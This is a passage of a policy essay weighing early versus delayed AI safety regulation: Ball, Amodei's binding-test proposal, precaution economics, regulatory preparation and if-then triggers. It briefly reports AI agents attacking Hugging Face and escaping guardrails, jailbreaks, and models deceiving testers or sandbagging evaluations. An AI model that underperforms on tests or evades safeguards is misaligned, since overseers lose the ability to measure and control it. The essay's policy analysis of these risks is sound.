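| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans argues that laboratory evidence is least reliable where the outcome depends on how people respond. A study of schools might find that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. Ball makes a similar claim about safeguards. Anthropic released its Fable model in 2026 with very restrictive safeguards, and he thought large-scale use would have shown the company how to loosen them without making the model less safe.

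The model fits the harms Gans had in mind, such as job losses and misinformation, much better than the catastrophes that binding safety standards are meant to prevent. He set aside catastrophic risk from future general AI. He also assumed that damage grows in proportion to adoption, but one group with a laboratory and the right AI system might cause a pandemic even if hardly anyone else used that system. The regulator in the model treats the absence of visible harm as evidence of safety, which is risky if an attack takes months to prepare. In the reversible case, the regulator can also withdraw AI as soon as it sees harm, which is not possible after an open-weight release.

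The regulator in Gans's model also has only one choice, how much use to allow. A safety standard that requires tests and incident reports may barely slow adoption and reveal more about each month of use. His argument counts against standards that keep products off the market, and may even support those that make developers share what they learn.

### Are the three conditions independent?

Ball put no numbers on his three conditions, but his argument relies heavily on the requirement that all of them hold. If each had a 30% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all three holding would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

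The three conditions are probably related. A sudden leap in ability would leave a company less time to build safeguards and a government less time to notice. Suppose that, after a leap, the chance of poor control rises to 60%, and that the chance of a government failing to respond is then 70%. The combined chance becomes 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 12.6%, almost five times the earlier figure. The condition about control is also easier to meet than it looks, since any one of the four routes is enough. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 34%.

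Moreover, even a thoroughly alarmed government can act too late because of the pacing problem. Ball's evidence from the pandemic shows that governments can act quickly, but closing restaurants did not require a new method for testing software, as AI safety standards may.

His best reply is that a leap might make a government response more likely, because a sudden threat gets attention in a way that slow problems such as the federal debt can fail to for decades. If a frightening leap cut the chance of government failure to 10%, the combined probability would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 1.8%, which is lower than if the conditions were unrelated. Supporters of an early law also have to show that it would have prevented the disaster, and a law written before anyone understood the danger might not have done so.

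The reply works only if the government can see the leap. In a June 2026 interview (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, The Cognitive Revolution), Ball said he expected developers to make more and more of their most important decisions before any public release. If a model first becomes dangerous inside a company, the public alarm he relied on may come late, unless the company has to report what it finds.

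### What the events of 2026 can test

Of the three conditions, government indifference is the easiest to check, and so far Ball looks largely right about it. The White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with abilities relevant to national security. In June the administration revoked public access to Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. In Congress, a draft Great American AI Act would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. By August members had also proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety, according to Fortune (2026).

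But Ball had also expected waiting to produce a better-informed law, and the first response was not one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block Mythos and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" and complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Officials had spent much of the previous year playing down the danger, and seven months earlier a draft executive order had dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". Ball called that attitude a mistake, though his own 2024 essay had described the risks behind SB 1047 as almost entirely speculative.

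The evidence on control is less favourable to Ball. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response, describing a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". Ball had argued that companies could control closed models by monitoring their customers, but the agents in this attack were the developer's own. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The attack weakens one of Ball's four reassurances, though it does not show that a model capable of catastrophe is loose.

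It is harder to judge whether models gain dangerous abilities suddenly, because people can disagree about when an ability became catastrophic. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that alarming cyber abilities arrived about when he had predicted, in late 2025 or early 2026, and that he still leans towards expecting continuous progress. That is evidence against a sudden, unforeseen jump, but it also weakens the case for having waited, since a government that could see the danger coming had time to prepare. Ball could fairly answer that a government can forecast what models will do without knowing how to write a good safety standard.

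By June 2026 he no longer wanted to wait on everything. He proposed turning the state transparency laws into federal law and having government-licensed private auditors check whether companies follow their own safety plans. He had an interest in the outcome, because he was about to join OpenAI, which would be subject to such audits and had expressed support for the general idea.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, had already objected to licensed verifiers in May. He argued that verifiers would need powers to demand information and revoke certificates, and legal definitions precise enough to audit against, which do not yet exist. The companies they inspected would also be paying them. Stout preferred clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and perhaps identity checks for access to the most sensitive capabilities. Ball conceded that his auditors would at first only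 hold companies to the companies' own plans. He thought nobody could yet write better plans, but that auditors would learn how by working inside the companies.

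## The case for binding rules before the evidence is complete

In June 2026, the same month Ball proposed his auditors, Amodei called for binding tests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed them.

A year earlier, when Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he called the ban too blunt but asked only for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He thought the risks were too unclear for more precise rules, but expected disclosure to let scientists and the public watch the risks emerge. Legislators could then use that information to write a well-targeted law.

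Drawing on his experience at Anthropic, Amodei writes that if the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. Such mistakes are much harder for a legislature to fix in a law than for a company to fix in its own policy.

He changed his position because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities he thought could disrupt the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. He expects that biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after. So he has strong evidence for one of the dangers he wants companies to test for, and forecasts for the others. He writes that the most powerful systems may eventually need controls like those on nuclear materials,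 but that it would be premature to write them now.

### What Anthropic's proposal covers

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

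Covered developers would have to test their models for the four dangers in Amodei's essay, publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage and give it access to their most capable models and unredacted reports. Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of such evaluators does not exist yet.

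In one version of the proposal, the agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Only the last ground for enforcement requires anyone to decide how much danger is too much, and the framework does not put a number on "significant". An agency could act on the other grounds while researchers are still working on the threshold.

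The framework is more tentative than the essay: it presents the blocking powers as options and suggests that legislators could start with a lighter version. Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he now also wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Those assessments would cover the pre-release decisions that concerned Ball.

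Federal policy is far less demanding. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a White House executive order lets companies volunteer their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. A bill from Senator Warner would make that access compulsory but would not require government approval. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, although the Democrats were about to take control of Congress.

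### Amodei's commercial interest

These rules would bind Amodei's company and might also protect it. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, notes that big AI companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than their smaller rivals. The revenue and spending thresholds spare the smallest companies, but a growing competitor would face the full cost once it crossed them. Ojha still finds Amodei hard to dismiss, because Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them after Anthropic took the lead.

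Amodei has more at stake now. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and each of its seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price might cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. That concern gives Amodei a reason to want weak rules, although he also has a reason to want costly ones that would hold off competitors.

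The company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than his essays are. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, would let the government halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and only before federal judges in Washington, D.C. Anthropic said the bill represented its June framework, but this test is much narrower than the four grounds above, which would let an agency act against a developer that had merely skipped its evaluation.

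Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the draft would also override some state laws. In June, however, Anthropic had said that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Common Dreams quotes a post he wrote after the November essay, in which he agreed with much of what Amodei had written but predicted that Anthropic would in practice keep opposing strong safety laws.

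Amodei's motives matter for judging his bill, but the argument for acting on incomplete evidence is much older than his company.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of that argument is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

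This rule is fairly modest because it applies only to serious or irreversible threats, and only to measures that are worth their cost. Applied to AI by analogy, it would let a government reject a safety standard because the standard would not work or would cost too much, but not merely because scientists still disagree about the danger. Stronger versions of the principle require the developer to show that a product is safe. Amodei's proposal leans that way for the largest developers, who would have to test before release and could lose the right to release if the results were bad.

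Principle 15 does not settle what a government should do if it expects to know much more soon. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines whether the prospect of better science justifies more prevention today or less. In its model, people use a good that may cause damage later, and scientific progress gradually reveals how bad the damage will be.

The answer depends on people's attitudes to risk. Write *u*(*c*) for the satisfaction people get from consuming *c*. Economists measure risk aversion, the dislike of gambles, by *A* = −*u*″/*u*′. They measure prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, by *P* = −*u*‴/*u*″. Gollier and colleagues found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if

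*P* > 2*A*

Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, γ. Then *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes γ < 1.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that people who hold back today have a reserve for tomorrow. Without research, each unit of reserve gives them one unit of consumption. With research, they have an even chance of good news, which lets them get two units safely. After bad news they still get one. The prospect of research then multiplies the value of an extra unit of reserve by

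½ × (1 + 2^(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.5, the reserve becomes 21% more valuable and people should hold back more. If γ is 1, nothing changes. If γ is 2, the reserve becomes 25% less valuable, because people expect to be better off tomorrow and need savings less.

Economists commonly assume values of 1 or more, which makes the prospect of better science a reason for somewhat less prevention now. The result is therefore a weak basis for a general rule of precaution. But Arrow and Fisher's separate argument about irreversibility still favours holding back from steps that nobody can undo. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich add a third possible justification, that people dislike not knowing the odds. For AI, irreversibility probably matters most, and it matters more for a model with published weights than for one that a company can withdraw.

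### How a demand for evidence can delay evidence

In all these models, governments simply wait for evidence to arrive. In practice, much of the evidence about dangerous AI systems comes from tests inside companies, which may not publish the results. A government that waits for proof of harm before requiring testing or incident reports may never get that proof.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable to good policy, but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They note that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation before, citing the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argue that policymakers who want evidence-based policy should first aim for rules that help people identify, study and debate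 the risks, and they list 15 such regulatory goals.

This is a strong argument for duties to test, report and give outsiders access. It is a much weaker argument for blocking a release, because blocking produces little evidence and may prevent some from emerging, as Gans's work on learning through use suggests. The argument is also awkward for people who want to wait, since someone has to collect the evidence they are waiting for.

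The historical comparison with tobacco is less decisive than it looks. Tobacco companies were resisting existing evidence about a product people had smoked for decades, whereas some AI risks concern models nobody has built yet. A person can sincerely doubt forecasts of those risks without wanting to protect an industry.

### Why a more powerful technology can call for more caution

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) work out how fast a government that learns simply by waiting should let a powerful technology spread. Their model has an old technology and a new one, such as AI, whose productivity grows faster. Each sector of the economy can switch to the new technology at any time.

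The new technology may also cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. Nobody knows in advance whether this will happen. If it does, each sector that uses the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power. Some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after discovering that students learn less with them.

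Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If μ₀ is the initial probability of a disaster and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the probability after *t* years without one is

μ = μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀)

A sector should switch once its yearly gain is larger than the expected loss from being stuck. If *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, that means

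*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

Here η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the two growth rates. The brackets contain the old output that a stuck sector gives up and the net damage it suffers, both added up over all future years.

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster, twice a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to include lesser harms as well. They assume that a disaster, if it happens, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the affected sectors are then stuck with the new technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. With those numbers, the formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have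 adopted the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining probability of disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is slow at first and speeds up as the fear of disaster fades. It starts slowly partly because people are cautious, and partly because the new technology is initially no more productive than the old one, so there is little to gain from switching.

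In the last two columns, the faster-growing technology spreads slightly more in the first 20 years because it soon offers larger gains, but after that, surprisingly, it should spread much more slowly. A stuck sector suffers damage every year, and the damage grows with the technology. Each $1 of net damage a year adds up to about $71 in today's money if the technology grows at 2.6%, and to $500 if it grows at 3.8%. The benefits of the faster technology are also much larger, but most of them lie far in the future, so society loses little by starting a few years late.

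This holds only if the damage is large and grows with the technology's power, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state in the published abstract. If an AI system became more capable without becoming more dangerous, that would be a reason to adopt it faster.

In the model, companies left to themselves also move too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose the damage in one sector would be four times its output, and the firm deciding when to adopt the technology would bear half of that. With the slower-growing technology, the sector should wait about 40 years, but the firm would switch after about 29. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on use, or a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until a set date. They prove that some such sandbox is better than leaving the firms alone, assuming that no firm bears the full damage and that sectors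 differ only in how much damage they face.

The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain. Their model also leaves out a government's aversion to risk and anything extra it might learn from early use, both of which matter for safety standards. They note that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best. An effective safety standard would prevent misuse, so the model could support standards as a way to speed up adoption.

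The model is also too optimistic for AI. It lowers the probability of disaster after each year without one, even though the technology becomes more powerful in the meantime. An AI system too weak to help anyone cause a pandemic will not cause one, so its clean record reveals little about its successor. A government that learned so little from each safe year would have reason to be even more careful than the table suggests. The model also includes only one government, so it leaves out what happens if another country adopts the technology first.

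### Precaution does not say which rule to write

A government can accept all of this and still not know what to require. Gollier and Treich say that putting the principle into practice is difficult, and warn that people can misuse it for demagogy or protectionism. Companies' proposals have the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. The plan explains in detail how federal law would override state law, but gives much less detail on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies that the rest of the plan depends on.

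The suspension of Anthropic's Fable model in June showed what can happen when a government acts without a settled standard. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), officials cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and said that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides began working on a common method for judging jailbreaks only after this dispute.

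Supporters of early rules can reply that a law doesn't have to set the final threshold. It can start with duties that are useful under almost any theory of the danger, such as outside access and incident reports, and let a regulator add the rest. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it asked for regulators to have the power to update the rules. The worked example also supports a standard that the government can correct.

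The reply is a weaker defence of the power to block a release. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine what dangers a given model might pose. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. If they are right about the tests, a pass should be treated as weak evidence of safety, and a law would have to limit what companies may claim about models that pass. The law could still penalise companies that refuse testing.

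### Strict rules may move development elsewhere

President Trump has argued for milder rules, saying that China could otherwise catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Some people see Europe as a warning about regulation. The economist Jason Furman writes in *Regulating AI* that the United States is well ahead of Europe in AI development for many reasons, including greater flexibility. Because he cites many reasons, the comparison cannot show how much regulation contributed.

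The economics of precaution partly supports the objection. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global. A company or country that holds back bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. This is a good reason to prefer binding law to voluntary restraint, but it also suggests one country's law may not be enough.

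In reply, Amodei proposes restricting what competitors can buy. He credits export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment with much of America's lead over China, and thinks tighter controls would give American companies room to be careful. He also wants democracies to form a coalition with compatible safety rules, so that a company would gain less by moving from one member to another. A rule on releases also applies to foreign developers that want to sell in the country that adopts it, although it cannot stop them from publishing a model's weights abroad.

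Whether the lead is long enough depends on what the rule delays. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of a foreign rival and testing adds two months before each release. If the developer can train its next model during testing, each release comes two months late, and the lead falls to six months and stays there. If testing also delays the training of each successor, the delays accumulate and the lead is gone after four models. Amodei's June proposal is closer to the first case. His November proposal, which would let the government stop training too, could lead to the second if the reviews were slow.

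There is little direct evidence that strict AI safety rules drive developers away, partly because few places have tried them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with rules abroad up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

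## The case for building regulators now and setting rules later

A government that cannot yet write a good safety standard can still prepare to write one. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid restrictive rules for now and build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate quickly if the need becomes clear. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law and AI, and Charlie Bullock, the critic of Anthropic's draft bill, is a research fellow there. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented their idea in his newsletter as a third way between regulating and not regulating (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*).

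Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

- AI may, within ten years, change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They call this "transformative AI".
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such important military uses to some degree.
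- Building the institutions to do so takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption conflicts with Ball's 2024 expectation that an alarmed government would act within weeks. They reply that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers all take years.

The second assumption is their reason for not writing detailed rules yet. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping of music that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

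The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend on it. They think that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost of almost any realistic measure. That argument is too permissive because it would justify nearly every project that might help. It also assumes that money is the main constraint, although governments are competing with AI companies for a small number of specialists, and those assigned to useless projects are unavailable for useful ones.

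### Which duties would apply now

Several of their measures would bind developers immediately.

| Measure | Proposal | Would it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Reporting | Developers give a federal agency more sensitive details | Yes |
| Audits | Outsiders check the plans and whether developers follow them | Yes, once transparency and reporting are established |
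| Whistleblower protection | Employers may not punish staff for reporting serious dangers | Yes |
| Security of model weights | The government writes standards for preventing theft | No, unless they become a condition of federal contracts |
| Testing capacity | The government funds its own testers and supports independent ones | Not at first |
| Updatable definitions | An agency decides, and can revise, what counts as a "frontier model" | Only through the rules that use the definition |
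| Hiring | The government pays experts more and recruits them faster | No |
| State laws | Congress leaves them alone until it has settled a federal approach | They keep existing duties in force |

Winter and Bullock would postpone mainly the limits on how dangerous a model may be and the power to stop a model that exceeds them.

They expect the early duties to be light for developers. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

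Whistleblower protection matters most when a dangerous act is legal. Winter and Bullock note that a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Mythos to the public without warning. An employee who reported the plan would therefore not have been reporting a crime. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their work involves assessing or managing such risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that covers the employees SB 53 leaves out.

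Their argument for updatable definitions is based on SB 1047, the California bill that Ball opposed. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the model it was built on. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition much sooner. An earlier version of SB 1047 left more to a regulator. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed threshold to reassure small companies, which would otherwise have had to trust the regulator not to lower it.

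Leaving weight security voluntary is odd, because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. Winter and Bullock themselves say that a government can't keep its options open if a foreign power has already taken the model. If irreversibility is the best reason for acting early, the first binding rules should include protection against theft. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's plan for a federal law, would require developers to secure their unreleased weights.

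### What preparation is worth

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much preparation can help. Suppose a government with no regulator could bring in a postponed standard 18 months later than an early one, and a prepared government only 6 months later. If the window lasts 24 months on average, preparation raises the chance that it is still open from 47% to 78% and reduces the expected loss from waiting from 27.7 to 17.1.

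On these invented numbers, a government should be willing to pay up to 10.6 for preparation, slightly more than the standard costs for one period. But adopting a repealable standard at once would still be better, because it costs only 15.4. Waiting with preparation is better only if the alternative is a permanent standard, which costs 20, and preparation costs less than about 3.

The case for postponing the main rules therefore depends, as Ball's did, on how hard early rules are to undo. Winter and Bullock say that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. The case for preparation does not depend on this, because a government that adopts a standard today also needs people who can find and correct its faults. Someone can agree with Winter and Bullock about building a regulator and still reject their advice to wait before giving it rules to enforce.

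### How an if-then commitment works

Winter and Bullock briefly suggest that regulators could use if-then commitments, which are duties written in advance that take effect when a specified event occurs. A complete commitment has a trigger, a way to measure whether it has occurred, a response and a deadline.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example in which the trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six capabilities that might deserve this kind of advance planning.

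Measurement is the hardest part. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another only ordinary sources such as textbooks, then count how many in each group could make the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024 most testers used simpler tasks, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

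Simple tests are useful because they are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably cannot replace an expert adviser, provided the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. A model that does well may or may not be dangerous, so it needs a harder test. Regulators can use simple tests to clear weak models and save the harder, more expensive tests for the rest.

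The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. To leave a margin for error, the rule can require these safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near.

The deadline in this example is an event instead of a date. The developer must have the safeguards ready before it releases or even stores a model with the dangerous capability. A developer without them would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear, since otherwise it might finish training a model it isn't allowed to keep.

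### An example: automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. In response, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a plan that would apply only if such research became dangerous.

IFP thinks the companies may be close to fully automating their research, but finds the effects harder to predict. Anthropic's measurements suggest that AI capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, while independent measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An if-then plan suits this kind of disagreement because people who expect no acceleration also expect the plan never to take effect.

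IFP's possible trigger thresholds include an unusually fast rate of improvement from one model to the next, an AI system that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and incidents of AI misbehaviour that together cause a certain amount of harm. IFP offers these as illustrations, without proposing numbers. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, to develop thresholds with advice from companies and independent testers.

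The government would need to know how fast a company's internal models are improving, how much computing power their experiments use and how often people check the work. IFP wants companies to publish this information but recommends against requiring it by law. It would require disclosure only on matters such as risk management and incidents. This weakens the plan because a company approaching a threshold based on its rate of progress could stop publishing the figures that would reveal it. IFP would also place CAISI staff inside the companies, which might solve the problem if the companies gave them enough access.

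A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and researchers away from the risky work. It could move them to diffusion, which means running existing models for more customers and building new applications, or to research on safety and on society's defences.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for automated research, 30% for customers and 10% for safety. If it cuts automated research to 30% and splits the freed computing power equally between the other two, customers get 45% and safety gets 25%. Safety research then has two and a half times as much computing power as before, and no data centre has to shut down. IFP says AI capabilities might still improve much faster under such a plan than they do today.

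IFP asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stayed exponential, but leaves the question open. If the threshold were a fourfold acceleration, research would advance as much during a three-month review as it previously did in a year. A plan for fast-moving research therefore needs a short deadline, and probably temporary limits while officials decide.

IFP's plan is also less binding than a full if-then commitment. Crossing a threshold would only make the government and companies consider moving resources. IFP does not think present conditions justify doing so, and it does not ask anyone to commit in advance to particular guidelines. It thinks the main benefit is that officials and companies would plan together before an emergency.

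### Leicht's two objections

Leicht, who argued that comprehensive rules would aim at a moving target, thinks conditional rules are elegant in theory but work badly in practice. He objects first that nobody can measure the triggers well enough. If the law leaves the decision to a panel of experts, companies cannot tell when the rule will apply. If it names a precise test, developers can train their models for that test or, worse, deliberately make a dangerous model underperform on it, which researchers call "sandbagging".

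A margin for error helps with honest mistakes in testing but does little against deception. The early duties in Winter and Bullock's plan would offer better protection. Auditors could look for signs of sandbagging, and employees who knew about it could report it without losing their jobs. These measures work less well if the model itself detects the test and underperforms, because employees may not know this is happening.

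Legislators could also choose a trigger that is harder to fake, such as an incident that causes a stated amount of damage, but people would have to suffer that damage first. That may be tolerable for small cyberattacks, which can warn of larger ones, but a first biological attack could be a catastrophe.

Another possible reply is to reverse the default, so that the safeguards apply to every model from the largest developers until tests show that a particular model is well below the danger level. Unclear results would then leave the safeguards in place instead of delaying them. But this is close to an ordinary binding standard, and many people like if-then rules because they want weaker models left alone.

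Leicht's other objection is that voters reward legislators for doing something about a problem, and an if-then law may do nothing visible for years. He thinks such laws work best on subjects the public ignores, and the public no longer ignores AI. He similarly argues that small measures in general make weak campaign messages, as when a politician calls AI the riskiest technology ever and then proposes a reporting duty.

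The Carnegie Endowment paper gives a reason to think such conditional laws could pass anyway. People who expect dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, while those who expect them in decades, or never, would accept little more than the cost of testing. Legislators could also put the conditional rule in the same bill as duties that start immediately, so they have something to show voters.

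Winter and Bullock say their own measures are politically realistic, and recent experience supports that claim. California and New York have passed transparency laws, while observers have treated a Senate bill to create a federal testing programme as a political gesture with no serious chance of passing. The passage of the state laws does not rebut Leicht's point about conditional rules, because those laws impose duties that companies must meet straight away.

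### Powers that governments misuse or never use

Libertarians worry instead that a capable regulator, once built, will look for reasons to regulate. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving someone a hammer and seeing them start to hallucinate nails. They accept that this could happen, but argue that most of their proposed measures provide information and expertise, which are hard to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies.

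They also left broader emergency powers out of their plan. In April they wrote that the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. This example makes their answer about supervision less reassuring, because the White House is one of the two bodies they rely on to supervise American agencies. If the president abuses these powers, Congress and the courts have to stop it.

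Governments intervene even when their institutions are weak, as the White House's improvised response to Mythos showed. A better-prepared government might have acted just as forcefully, but it could have told the company what to fix.

People who fear AI more than they fear regulators worry instead that the government will build these powers and never use them. Winter and Bullock want the government to act when the need "becomes clear", but do not say what would make it clear. Bullock (2026) later concedes that he can't promise everyone will agree on when AI is advanced enough to make regulation a matter of national security.

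*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how a government could keep putting off the decision. It lists triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since met all of them or come close, so companies should now pause.

Triggers written in hindsight are weak evidence of what people would have agreed to in 2020. Some might have been bad triggers, since a model that deceives researchers in an artificial test may be unable to do much harm. Still, without a written trigger, officials can treat each new capability as less serious than the one that would justify action. A law could limit this delay by setting a date on which the regulator must either adopt a standard or publish its reasons for waiting. It would also have to specify what happens if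 the regulator misses the date.

### Some rules have to come before others

OpenAI's federal plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. This is an if-then commitment whose trigger depends on the regulator's abilities instead of the model's. The plan includes no way to measure those abilities and no deadline for CAISI to acquire them. If Congress underfunded CAISI, the requirement might never take effect.

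CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed the legal deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. The evaluation requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on the plan.

If developers submitted six models every three months and CAISI could evaluate only four, OpenAI's plan would allow the other two to go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, or enough funding to keep up. An extension alone would help only if CAISI's capacity fell short temporarily. After a year at these rates, eight models would be waiting, and CAISI would need six months to evaluate them even if no new ones arrived.

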